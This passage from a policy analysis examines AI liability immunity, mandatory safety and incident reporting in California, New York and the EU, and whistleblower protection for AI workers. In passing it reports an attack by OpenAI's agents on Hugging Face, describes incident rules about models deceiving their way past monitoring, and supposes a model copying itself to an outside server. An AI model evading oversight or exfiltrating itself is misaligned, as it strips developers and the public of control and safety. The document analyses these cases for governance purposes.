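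The earlier example of a disaster with a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm gives a rough idea of what immunity could cost victims. Their expected uncompensated loss was $30 million. Suppose SB 3444 cuts their chance of winning from 70% to 40%, as in the table, even though the developer has written a frank document. The loss doubles to $60 million, and the extra candor would have to halve the chance of disaster to bring it back to $30 million. If the developer writes nothing frank and victims win only 5% of the time, the loss is $95 million. The published reports would then have to cut the chance of disaster by about two-thirds, and a report as vague as the one about "strengthened" safeguards is unlikely to do that.

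The public would have received little in exchange for the immunity. California already requires published frameworks and risk summaries without giving developers immunity, and Illinois chose to do the same and add audits. Since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois law, legislators evidently don't need to offer immunity to get these documents. They might still need to offer something for franker documents, but SB 3444 would have given developers the same immunity however vague their reports were.

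Illinois voters seem to dislike the idea. PPC Land cites a poll by the Secure AI Project, a group that campaigned for SB 315, in which 90% of respondents opposed exempting AI companies from liability. By the group's description, the question did not mention what companies would publish in return, so the poll is better evidence of opposition to immunity alone than to immunity in exchange for safety reports.

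Protection from punitive damages alone might encourage candor while leaving victims better off than immunity from lawsuits would. A legislature could grant it to a developer that promptly published a specific, unfavorable finding about a model that later caused harm. Victims could still recover their losses by proving negligence. The developer would have less to fear from admitting what it knew, but also less to fear from releasing the model anyway.

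## Compulsory risk and incident reports in California, New York and the EU

SB 3444 would have rewarded companies for publishing safety documents. A reporting law instead makes it illegal not to publish them, which changes the advice a company's lawyer can give. Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model can evade its monitoring. If reporting is voluntary, the lawyer can weigh the benefits of disclosure against a possible lawsuit years later and recommend saying nothing. If reporting is mandatory, saying nothing breaks the law, and a plaintiff who later finds the test results can tell the jury that the company hid them from the state.

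The reporting duty also binds competitors. A developer that volunteers bad results may lose customers to a rival that had equally bad results and kept quiet, but it loses less business if both have to publish. However, a rival's report doesn't reduce what a developer owes its own victims. It may even help the victims, because if it describes a cheap safeguard, their lawyers can ask why the developer didn't use it.

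### What California requires

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework covering ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards for models that reach them, the use of outside evaluators, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its overseers. The developer must follow the framework and review it every year. If it makes an important change, it must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days.

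Legislators let developers set the thresholds and safeguards. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) objects that the act yields only "disclosure of intentions" when catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance. The duty to follow the document also gives lawyers a reason to keep its promises vague, as with SB 3444.

When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. The report summarizes the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps the developer took under its framework. The developer can put this information in the system card, the technical document that companies usually publish with a new model.

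Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Fear of a lawsuit is not a permitted reason, but an embarrassing result may also be a trade secret. The act does not require anyone outside the company to check the redactions. The five-year rule helps plaintiffs, who can demand the full text in discovery.

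The public learns much less about models that a company uses only internally, which may be its most capable ones. An earlier draft of California's law would have made developers publish their risk assessments of these models too. Legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Large developers now send summaries of the assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. OES must keep the summaries from staff who have no specific need to see them.

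Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report to OES need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. A large developer that fails to report an incident faces the same maximum fine of $1 million as one that misleads the public.

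Most events qualify only if they cause serious harm. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and loss of control of a model both count if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true also counts. A developer must report an event that hurt nobody only if a model used deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

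These limits mattered within a year. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold. The attack had killed nobody, and in September 2025 legislators had narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. The act therefore often doesn't require developers to report near misses, when they and their competitors could still prevent the disaster.

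OpenAI announced the attack anyway. A month later it asked for a stronger law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). It requested that SB 53 "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI had already received the bad publicity, so it had little to lose from a rule that would make its competitors report similar events.

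### New York's shorter deadline and Europe's larger fines

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final text copies most of SB 53, including its definition of a critical safety incident, so New York might not require companies to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face either.

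Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the frameworks required in New York and California identical. But the wording of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* is slightly stricter. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while in California it must describe only how it "approaches" each one. New York developers also need the state's agreement to send their confidential summaries on a different schedule.

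The most important difference is the deadline for reporting incidents. A developer has 72 hours from deciding that a critical safety incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. If engineers see convincing evidence of an incident in the logs on Monday morning, the report is due on Thursday morning, even if the company's lawyers don't declare an incident until Friday. Putting off the conclusion therefore doesn't give the company more time. A report written in three days will probably contain more guesses, but the company can correct them in an amended report.

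The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires testing as well as reporting. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk." The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

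A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Companies that sign it promise to give the AI Office a Model Report containing their test results and their argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. They must usually bring in independent evaluators. The deadline for a first incident report ranges from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days, for some other serious harms. The code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, with a five-day deadline, so it might have applied to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta declined in 2025 and has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

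The AI Office sees far more than the public, because signatories publish summaries of these documents only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act, mainly the rules on "high-risk" uses such as hiring.

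| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First incident report | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay," or 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Duty to test models | Only as the developer's own framework provides | Only as the developer's own framework provides | Yes |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is larger |
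| Fines possible since | January 2026 | From January 2027 | August 2026 |

For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the European maximum is $300 million. According to Morrison Foerster, New York's legislators first set maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, then cut them by 90% in the amendments. Three American states now have laws of this kind, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers all three (California, New York and Illinois).

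### What "confidential" protects

SB 53 shields a confidential report only from public-records requests, so a victim can still demand the company's own copy in discovery. The act contains no privilege for reports, no rule against using them at trial and no clause providing that filing is not an admission. OES might invoke California's general privilege for official information to withhold its copy, but that privilege belongs to the state and does not cover the company's files.

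New York's RAISE Act has the same gap. It exempts the reports from the state's freedom of information law and does not change existing rights and remedies. Victims cannot sue a developer for violating the act itself, but they can use the developer's reports in a negligence case.

Legislatures have given other compulsory reports more protection. California drivers must report serious crashes, and the state's Vehicle Code keeps those reports out of any trial over the crash. Since 1910 federal law has required railroads to report accidents and has barred the use of the reports in damages suits. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no such clause, whether by choice or oversight, but legislators could add one in a single sentence.

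OES may also pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, federal authorities and appropriate state agencies. New York's new AI office must consider sending both incident reports and risk summaries to the attorney general, who can sue the company that wrote them. A developer therefore has reason to assume that a future opponent will read anything it files.

Filing a report does not concede legal fault in either state, and a jury could still find that the company took reasonable care. But the report is a party admission, so victims can generally use it as evidence that what it says is true. California's form makes the report more damaging because a developer reporting harm from a catastrophic risk must explain why the event qualifies. SB 53's definition covers only harm to which the developer's conduct will "materially contribute," so a developer whose explanation follows the definition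 comes close to conceding both foreseeability and causation.

Berman and Oberfield (2025) write in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that New York's governor wanted companies to be able to separate what they controlled from what third parties did. The amended act tries to protect large developers by letting them still argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. They could probably have argued that anyway, so the provision protects them less than a "not an admission" clause would.

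Companies that sign the EU's code recognize that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may reassure compliance officers, but it does not bind courts. The AI Act also requires the Commission and national authorities to protect confidential business information, but neither provision stops a claimant from seeking the company's own copy of the report.

European claimants have usually had a harder time getting documents than Americans. For products sold from December 9, 2026, a new product liability directive will let courts order a company to hand over relevant evidence if the claimant presents a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

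American discovery covers documents in a company's possession, including copies of those it sent abroad. A victim's lawyer in San Francisco could ask for the Model Report that a developer wrote for EU regulators. The report would probably be more useful to the lawyer than anything the developer sent to OES, because the European rules require more detail. A judge might restrict who can read the report to protect trade secrets, but the developer's lawyers would still have to write it with an American jury in mind.

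Developers might eventually get better protection through a federal law. SB 53 lets OES designate federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as California's, and developers can then comply with the state's rules by following the federal ones. If Congress passed Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act and OES designated it, developers could report to the Commerce Department, and the act would bar the use of those reports as evidence.

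### How compulsory disclosure can discourage testing

Compulsory disclosure can lead companies to do less research into their products' risks, according to a model in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012). A company can publish good results and withhold bad ones if disclosure is voluntary, but must publish both if it is compulsory, which makes the research worth less to it. Consumers learn more from each study under the compulsory rule, but there are fewer studies, and society can end up worse off. The same result holds when companies are liable for negligence.

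In their model, bad news hurts the company because customers pay less for a product they know is dangerous. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be customers, but the prospect of a lawsuit could affect the company in a similar way. Suppose a test costs $5 million and brings the developer $20 million in safety benefits, such as avoided accidents and repairs. There is a 20% chance that it reveals something that will cost the developer $100 million in liability if disclosed. The value of the test to the developer is:

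- if it may stay silent, $20 million − $5 million = **+$15 million**
- if it must disclose, $20 million − $5 million − (0.20 × $100 million) = **−$5 million**

The developer runs the test if it may stay silent and skips it if it must disclose. Skipping it is a loss for society, because the test is worth $15 million to society under either rule. The $100 million is not a cost to society as a whole, because the developer would have paid it to its victims.

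If disclosure is compulsory, the test is worth running for the developer only if the chance of a bad finding is below 15%. A developer would therefore keep running the tests it expects to pass and drop the ones most likely to reveal a danger. Its published reports would look reassuring and could still be entirely accurate.

The example understates the expected cost of silence, because victims may find the hidden result in discovery. Suppose they have a 50% chance of finding it, and hiding it raises the cost to $150 million. The expected cost of silence is then 0.20 × 0.50 × $150 million, or $15 million, which cancels out the value of the test. So the prospect of discovery can discourage testing even where no law requires a report, and compulsory disclosure makes the problem somewhat worse.

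The result also depends on how much the information is worth to the developer. If the test were worth $30 million to it, perhaps because the same flaw annoys paying customers, the developer would still gain $5 million by running the test under compulsory disclosure. Tests of whether a model follows instructions are probably valuable enough to run despite disclosure. A test of whether it could help someone make a pathogen is less likely to be, since few customers would notice whether it could.

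Polinsky and Shavell point out that liability for failing to disclose has the same drawback, so relying on failure-to-warn lawsuits wouldn't avoid the problem. Strict liability would avoid it in their model, because customers who can count on compensation have no reason to care about the risk. The size of the effect at AI companies is unknown.

### Requiring the test as well as the report

Under a duty to test, the developer in the example still expects to lose $5 million by testing and disclosing, but it can no longer legally avoid that loss by not testing. Whether it obeys depends on the penalty. A $1 million fine, SB 53's maximum for one violation, would be too small even if the state caught every offender. A $300 million fine would be enough if the chance of getting caught were above about 1.7%. A regulator that could block the model's release might not need a fine at all.

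The developer could also choose an easy test. Suppose a superficial version costs $1 million, brings $2 million in benefits and has only a 1% chance of uncovering the same $100 million problem. With compulsory disclosure, it breaks even:

$2 million − $1 million − (0.01 × $100 million) = 0.

The developer would lose $5 million by running the thorough test, so it would choose the superficial one and truthfully report finding nothing. To prevent this, a legislature has to specify the test or give the job to somebody other than the developer.

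SB 53 does neither. A developer must send OES a summary of "any assessment" of risk from internal use, but if it made no assessment, it has nothing to send. When it releases a model, it must summarize the assessments that its own framework called for. The framework must describe how the developer assesses its models, and the developer must follow it, so the developer cannot openly do nothing. But it can choose an undemanding program. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement.

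The European rules deal with the problem better, because they require evaluations and the code adds outside evaluators. California may follow. On November 18, 2026, the governor's office recommended that the state set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and expand incident reporting (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Newsom had already signed two bills that could help supply the testers. SB 813, in its final form, sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors.

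Independent testing would also make it harder for developers to avoid creating evidence. If an outside organization finds that a model can disable its monitoring, that organization will have a record of the finding no matter how the developer's engineers talk about it. But once the developer reads the result, victims can prove that it knew of the danger. A duty to test therefore uncovers dangers without reducing the company's legal risk from knowing about them.

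### How candid the 2026 filings were

In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53. It promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without assigning any tiers. The Midas Project, a watchdog that had accused OpenAI of breaking its commitments in February, alleges that the company violated SB 53 at least three times in 2026.

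OpenAI told Forlini and Nolan that it was "confident" it had complied. It had evaluated the models under its older Preparedness Framework and had given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. OpenAI was not hiding all its bad news, since it said that Astra could carry out advanced cyberattacks alone. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, the risk that became most awkward for OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The first omission came in June, before the attack, so fear of a lawsuit over the attack cannot explain the whole pattern. OpenAI may have treated the new framework as paperwork for regulators.

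Anthropic's reports have been fuller. Its August 2026 Risk Report runs to 186 pages. Two of the report's four risk ratings went up, although none is above "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). One rose because Anthropic had discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters meant to catch dangerous requests, which few plaintiffs' lawyers would have known to ask about. Mowshowitz, who later found Anthropic's prospectus evasive, was pleasantly surprised in *Anthropic Risk Report* by how much alarming information the company had volunteered. He made his praise conditional on the company not silently leaving out the worst.

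METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is one of the few outsiders able to check companies' risk reports. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), it read an unredacted version of that report and judged that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly. It was more critical of how Anthropic's later risk report, from February, handled the automation of AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report after the review.

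In an August report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR concluded in a November review that the report had understated the acceleration. In a separate assessment that month, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with the research had probably caused most of the change.

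METR's estimate does not prove that Anthropic hid anything, because the speed of research and the rate at which models improve are different quantities, and METR was assessing October, two months after the report. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, and it is unrelated to lawsuits, but it leaves the public relying on METR's word. If no reviewer had seen the internal data, readers would have had only the August figure.

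Little of this is due to SB 53. The act requires only summaries, whereas Anthropic published 186 pages, and no provision requires a developer to give an outside reviewer unredacted documents. The filings the act does require from Anthropic and OpenAI, such as the quarterly summaries of internal risk, are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how frank they are. OES will publish annual anonymized totals of the incidents it has reviewed starting in 2027, and New York will do the same starting in 2028. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may have to keep those totals vague to avoid identifying anyone.

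In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a first step meant to produce the evidence that later laws will need. They also want California to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face attack shows that the act falls far short of this.

These laws have little enforcement history. No fine under SB 53 is publicly known, and European regulators have had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August. When the California Attorney General sued OpenAI, he accused the company of ignoring its own internal policies, which is close to what SB 53 forbids. But he relied on older laws, which let him ask for court orders as well as money. Until a judge rules on a filing under SB 53, developers have to guess how much detail makes a summary adequate, and a cautious lawyer will probably favor less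 detail.

### Beliefs that no report has to contain

SB 53 requires transparency reports to summarize risk assessments and their results, but not executives' personal estimates. A chief executive who privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% can therefore approve a report that omits that number. The executive can also decline to discuss the subject in interviews, because the ban on misleading statements does not apply to silence.

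A legislature could require every developer to publish its best estimate of the chance of disaster. But each developer would probably produce its estimate by committee, with a lawyer present, and the published number might be well below the one its leaders give to friends. It would be very difficult to prove that the published number was insincere.

The First Amendment is another obstacle, because courts accept compulsory disclosure of uncontroversial facts more readily than of opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech, partly because it forced them to express views on controversial subjects. A law that required test results would be easier to defend than one that required executives to estimate the odds of human extinction.

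The reports may also leave out what engineers believe. If five people assess a model and one thinks it is too dangerous to release, the developer can truthfully report the team's conclusion and omit her objection. Legislators could require each assessment to record disagreement among the assessors without naming them. Regulators would then learn that somebody had objected, but on a team of five, her managers could easily identify her.

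## Protection for employees who disclose risks

A company decides what goes into its risk report, but an engineer who disagrees with the report could take her objection to the state herself. Victims of a disaster would sue the company rather than her. She would fear instead that the company could fire her, take back her shares or sue her for revealing its secrets. Whistleblower law tries to remove those threats so that someone who knows about a danger can disclose it even if her employer would rather stay silent.

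### Agreements that buy silence

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing, and that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter objecting to such agreements. They also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the dangers they feared came from legal conduct.

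SB 53 bars frontier developers from making or enforcing contracts that prevent the disclosures it protects. It does not ban non-disparagement agreements in general, so a company may still be able to use one against an employee who criticizes its models on television. The act also does not mention former employees like Kokotajlo.

### Whom California protects

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to a "covered employee," someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a court could read this definition to cover everyone who works on information security, or only the few safety team members who specialize in catastrophic risk.

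An earlier version of the bill protected any employee, according to a California Legislature analysis. Legislators also removed contractors late in the bill's passage, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticizes the late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards. Excluding contractors matters because frontier developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behavior.

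To be protected, a covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The danger doesn't have to involve a broken law, but it has to be very large. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not be enough, and worries that employees will stay silent because they can't calculate how much harm a new kind of risk might do.

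Employees outside the covered group have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected violations of law, including violations of SB 53. A product engineer is therefore protected if she reports that her company missed a filing deadline, but not if she reports that a legal release could kill thousands of people.

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. It does not protect her if she goes to a journalist, even in an emergency. It also leaves "federal authority" undefined, and LawAI doubts that the term includes members of Congress. If she reports a danger that breaks no law, the attorney general has no clear mandate to act.

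SB 53 also requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. Developers have to update the employee every month and pass the reports and responses to officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director the employee accuses. An employee can use this channel if she believes in good faith what she reports, but she needs reasonable cause for that belief to win a retaliation claim. LawAI expects that companies could often work out who wrote a report, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them from trying.

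If the company retaliates, the employee can sue, but retaliation is hard to prove because companies rarely admit to it. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. In a case under SB 53, the employee would only have to show that her protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway.

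A judge can also order temporary relief before the trial, and must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees when deciding whether to. An employee who wins can recover damages and attorney's fees. The state's own penalty is $10,000 per violation, according to LawAI. By comparison, J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million in 2024 to settle a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charge that its agreements discouraged clients from reporting to the agency.

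### What European law adds

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, usually called the Whistleblower Directive, protects far more people. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers and suppliers' staff, as well as people who have left and job applicants who report what they learned during recruitment. It also protects whistleblowers' colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. LawAI thinks the lack of such protection could discourage whistleblowers in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

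These people may report a "breach," which includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically breaking it. They can go to a public authority without telling the company first. A whistleblower can also go public if an authority she reported to has taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. She doesn't have to wait if she has reasonable grounds to believe the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that an authority would be unlikely to deal with it effectively.

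The EU Whistleblower Directive gives an employee immunity for breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing a trade secret if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach of the law. It doesn't excuse her if she committed a separate crime, such as hacking, to get the information. If she reports a breach and then suffers a detriment such as dismissal, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer has to justify what it did.

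The European Commission's AI Office opened a reporting channel for AI workers in November 2025. Employees and contractors can write anonymously in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The EU Whistleblower Directive's protection against retaliation has applied to reports of AI Act violations since August 2, 2026.

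An employee in California can also use the European channel, but the Directive will not stop an American employer from firing her. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) suggests she might still choose it for its confidentiality and expertise. AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, advised the AI Office on the channel and admits it can't verify the confidentiality protections in practice.

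### The federal bill

The United States has no federal whistleblower statute written for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with Chris Coons, a Democrat, and four other senators. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress or their own superiors. Like SB 53, it would not protect disclosures to the press.

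A worker could report a violation of federal law involving AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced model, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. She would not have to show that the danger could cause a catastrophe. A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department had not decided it within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, double back pay and compensation. No employment contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration.

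The bill has broad support outside Congress. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, lists 22 groups that support it. But PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a page that tracks the bill, shows no progress beyond the Senate committee that received it in 2025. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defense bill, but only a committee had done so in the Senate. Grassley's standalone bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

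### An omitted test result

Suppose a safety researcher helps test a new model, and in 4 of 50 runs it copies itself to an outside server. The company leaves this out of its published risk report. Its lawyers explain that the test was exploratory and not part of the company's safety framework, so SB 53 did not require a summary. The researcher thinks the omission is dangerous, but she can't name a law it breaks.

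| Her position | Whom she may tell | When the law protects her |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee in California | Attorney general, a federal authority, her superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate | If she reasonably believes that the danger is catastrophic or that the report violates SB 53 |
| Other employee in California | A government agency, her superior, or a colleague who can investigate | Only if she reasonably suspects a violation |
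| Contractor in California | Nobody with SB 53's protection | Not under SB 53 |
| Worker under EU law | The company or the AI Office, and the public if the conditions are met | If she reasonably suspects a breach, or conduct that defeats a rule's purpose |
| Worker under the federal bill, if it passes | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or her superior | If she reasonably believes that the company failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger |

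In California, a covered employee would do best to raise both the danger and a possible violation. A model that copies itself may be escaping its developer's control, but to establish the danger she would still have to explain how this could kill dozens of people or cause $1 billion in damage. She could also argue that the omission made the report materially misleading, which would be a violation. The company might defeat that accusation with SB 53's good-faith exception, but she would still be protected if she had reasonable cause to suspect a violation.

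Attaching the test logs would be riskier. A 2016 federal law gives people immunity for revealing trade secrets confidentially to officials, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If she reports the result as dangerous but not illegal, that immunity may not apply. SB 53 would stop the company from using a contract to block her report, but it doesn't expressly protect her from a trade secrets lawsuit.

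A researcher in the company's Paris office could send the logs to the AI Office with more confidence. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so hiding a test result might defeat the purpose of those rules even if it broke none of them. But the Directive has no separate category for dangers that are legal. If hiding the result was consistent with both the wording and the purpose of European law, she would be protected only if she could show that she reasonably believed otherwise. The Directive protects more people and lets them disclose risks in more ways, while Grassley's bill would better protect someone who thinks the law itself is inadequate.

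### Whether protected employees speak up

Most of the evidence comes from finance, where the wrongdoing is usually illegal. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of the cases, more than auditors or the SEC did. Among employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities.

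The study also suggests that money matters more than job protection. In health care, where a whistleblower can receive part of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Congress strengthened job protection at public companies in 2002, but the study found no sign that employees exposed a larger share of frauds afterward. SB 53, the Directive and Grassley's bill offer protection without a reward. An AI researcher with millions of dollars in shares might need more than the prospect of double back pay to disclose a risk.

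In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) compared states that raised unemployment benefits at different times. They found that workers reported more safety problems to the government when losing a job would cost them less. This supports the idea that fear of retaliation keeps people quiet, although unemployment benefits are tiny compared with what a frontier AI researcher could lose.

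In 2010, Congress created a program under which the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. Tips rose from about 3,000 in fiscal year 2012 to more than 18,000 in 2023, but these totals include mistaken and trivial reports.

*Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) examined how companies responded to the federal whistleblower reward program. Some companies already faced similar state laws because state pension funds owned their shares, so the study used them as a comparison group. After the federal program began, the newly exposed companies became 12% to 22% less likely to commit accounting fraud, relative to the comparison group. If companies concealed less because an employee might report them, they probably became more honest with investors, though they may also have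 had less to hide.

Internal reports may help companies as well. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) examined more than a million reports from employees of American public companies. Companies with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. The reports may not be the cause, since well-managed companies probably both encourage complaints and avoid trouble in other ways.

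There is much less evidence about AI. California's attorney general must publish anonymized totals of covered employees' reports every year, starting in 2027, so there were no official state figures for 2026. The totals will be hard to interpret, because a lack of reports could mean either that employees have little to complain about or that they are afraid to report.

### Why a company might tell fewer people

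None of these studies measured whether companies put less in writing. Accounting law requires companies to keep books, which makes it harder for a fraudulent company to avoid creating records. No comparable law requires an AI developer to record its engineers' doubts. If an AI company's lawyers vetoed sensitive studies, as Meta's allegedly did after the Haugen leak, the next whistleblower would have less to disclose.

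A simple calculation shows why a company might respond in either way. Suppose a developer has a bad test result that will cost it $100 million if it discloses it, and $150 million if it hides the result and an employee exposes it. If *n* employees know, and each independently has a chance *p* of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Now suppose that a whistleblower law raises *p* from 2% to 6%.

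| | 20 employees know | 5 employees know |
|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 33% chance of exposure, expected cost $50 million | 10% chance, $14 million |
| After the law | 71% chance, $106 million | 27% chance, $40 million |

Before the law, hiding the result is cheaper for a company than disclosing it, even if 20 employees know. After the law, a company where 20 employees know does better by disclosing first. But it does better still by telling only five employees, unless not telling the other 15 costs it more than $60 million, for example because engineers take longer to fix the fault. Before the law, telling only five saves the company just $36 million or so.

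Legal protection for employees who disclose risks makes companies more candid about faults that many people must understand to repair, because any of those people could disclose them. It may make companies more secretive about findings that a small team can keep to itself, such as a test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Employees also influence one another, so the chance of exposure may depend more on whether anyone is willing to speak up first than on how many people know.

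A legislature could require developers to preserve test logs and give independent evaluators access to them, which would make it harder to keep a finding within a small team. It would also need to protect those evaluators from retaliation. LawAI notes that SB 53 gives companies that evaluate models no such protection, so a developer could respond to an unwelcome report by ending the evaluator's contract.

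### Statements that remain usable in court

Whistleblower law bars employers from retaliating against employees who disclose risks, but it does not restrict lawsuits by injured people against the company. They can therefore still use a chief executive's public estimate of the chance of catastrophe against the company. Even if the executive counted as a covered employee and gave the estimate to the attorney general in confidence, SB 53 would protect her job without limiting the company's liability.

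A document that a whistleblower hands over can also become evidence against the company. SB 53 exempts her report from public-records requests, but the attorney general can pass it to other agencies, and victims can demand the underlying records in discovery. In federal court the report itself might count as a party admission if she wrote it before leaving the company.

The internal channel's quarterly updates give officers and directors knowledge that can support punitive damages against the company. If an engineer reports in March that a safeguard does not work, and the company releases the model in July with the safeguard still broken, it will struggle to argue that its leaders did not know.

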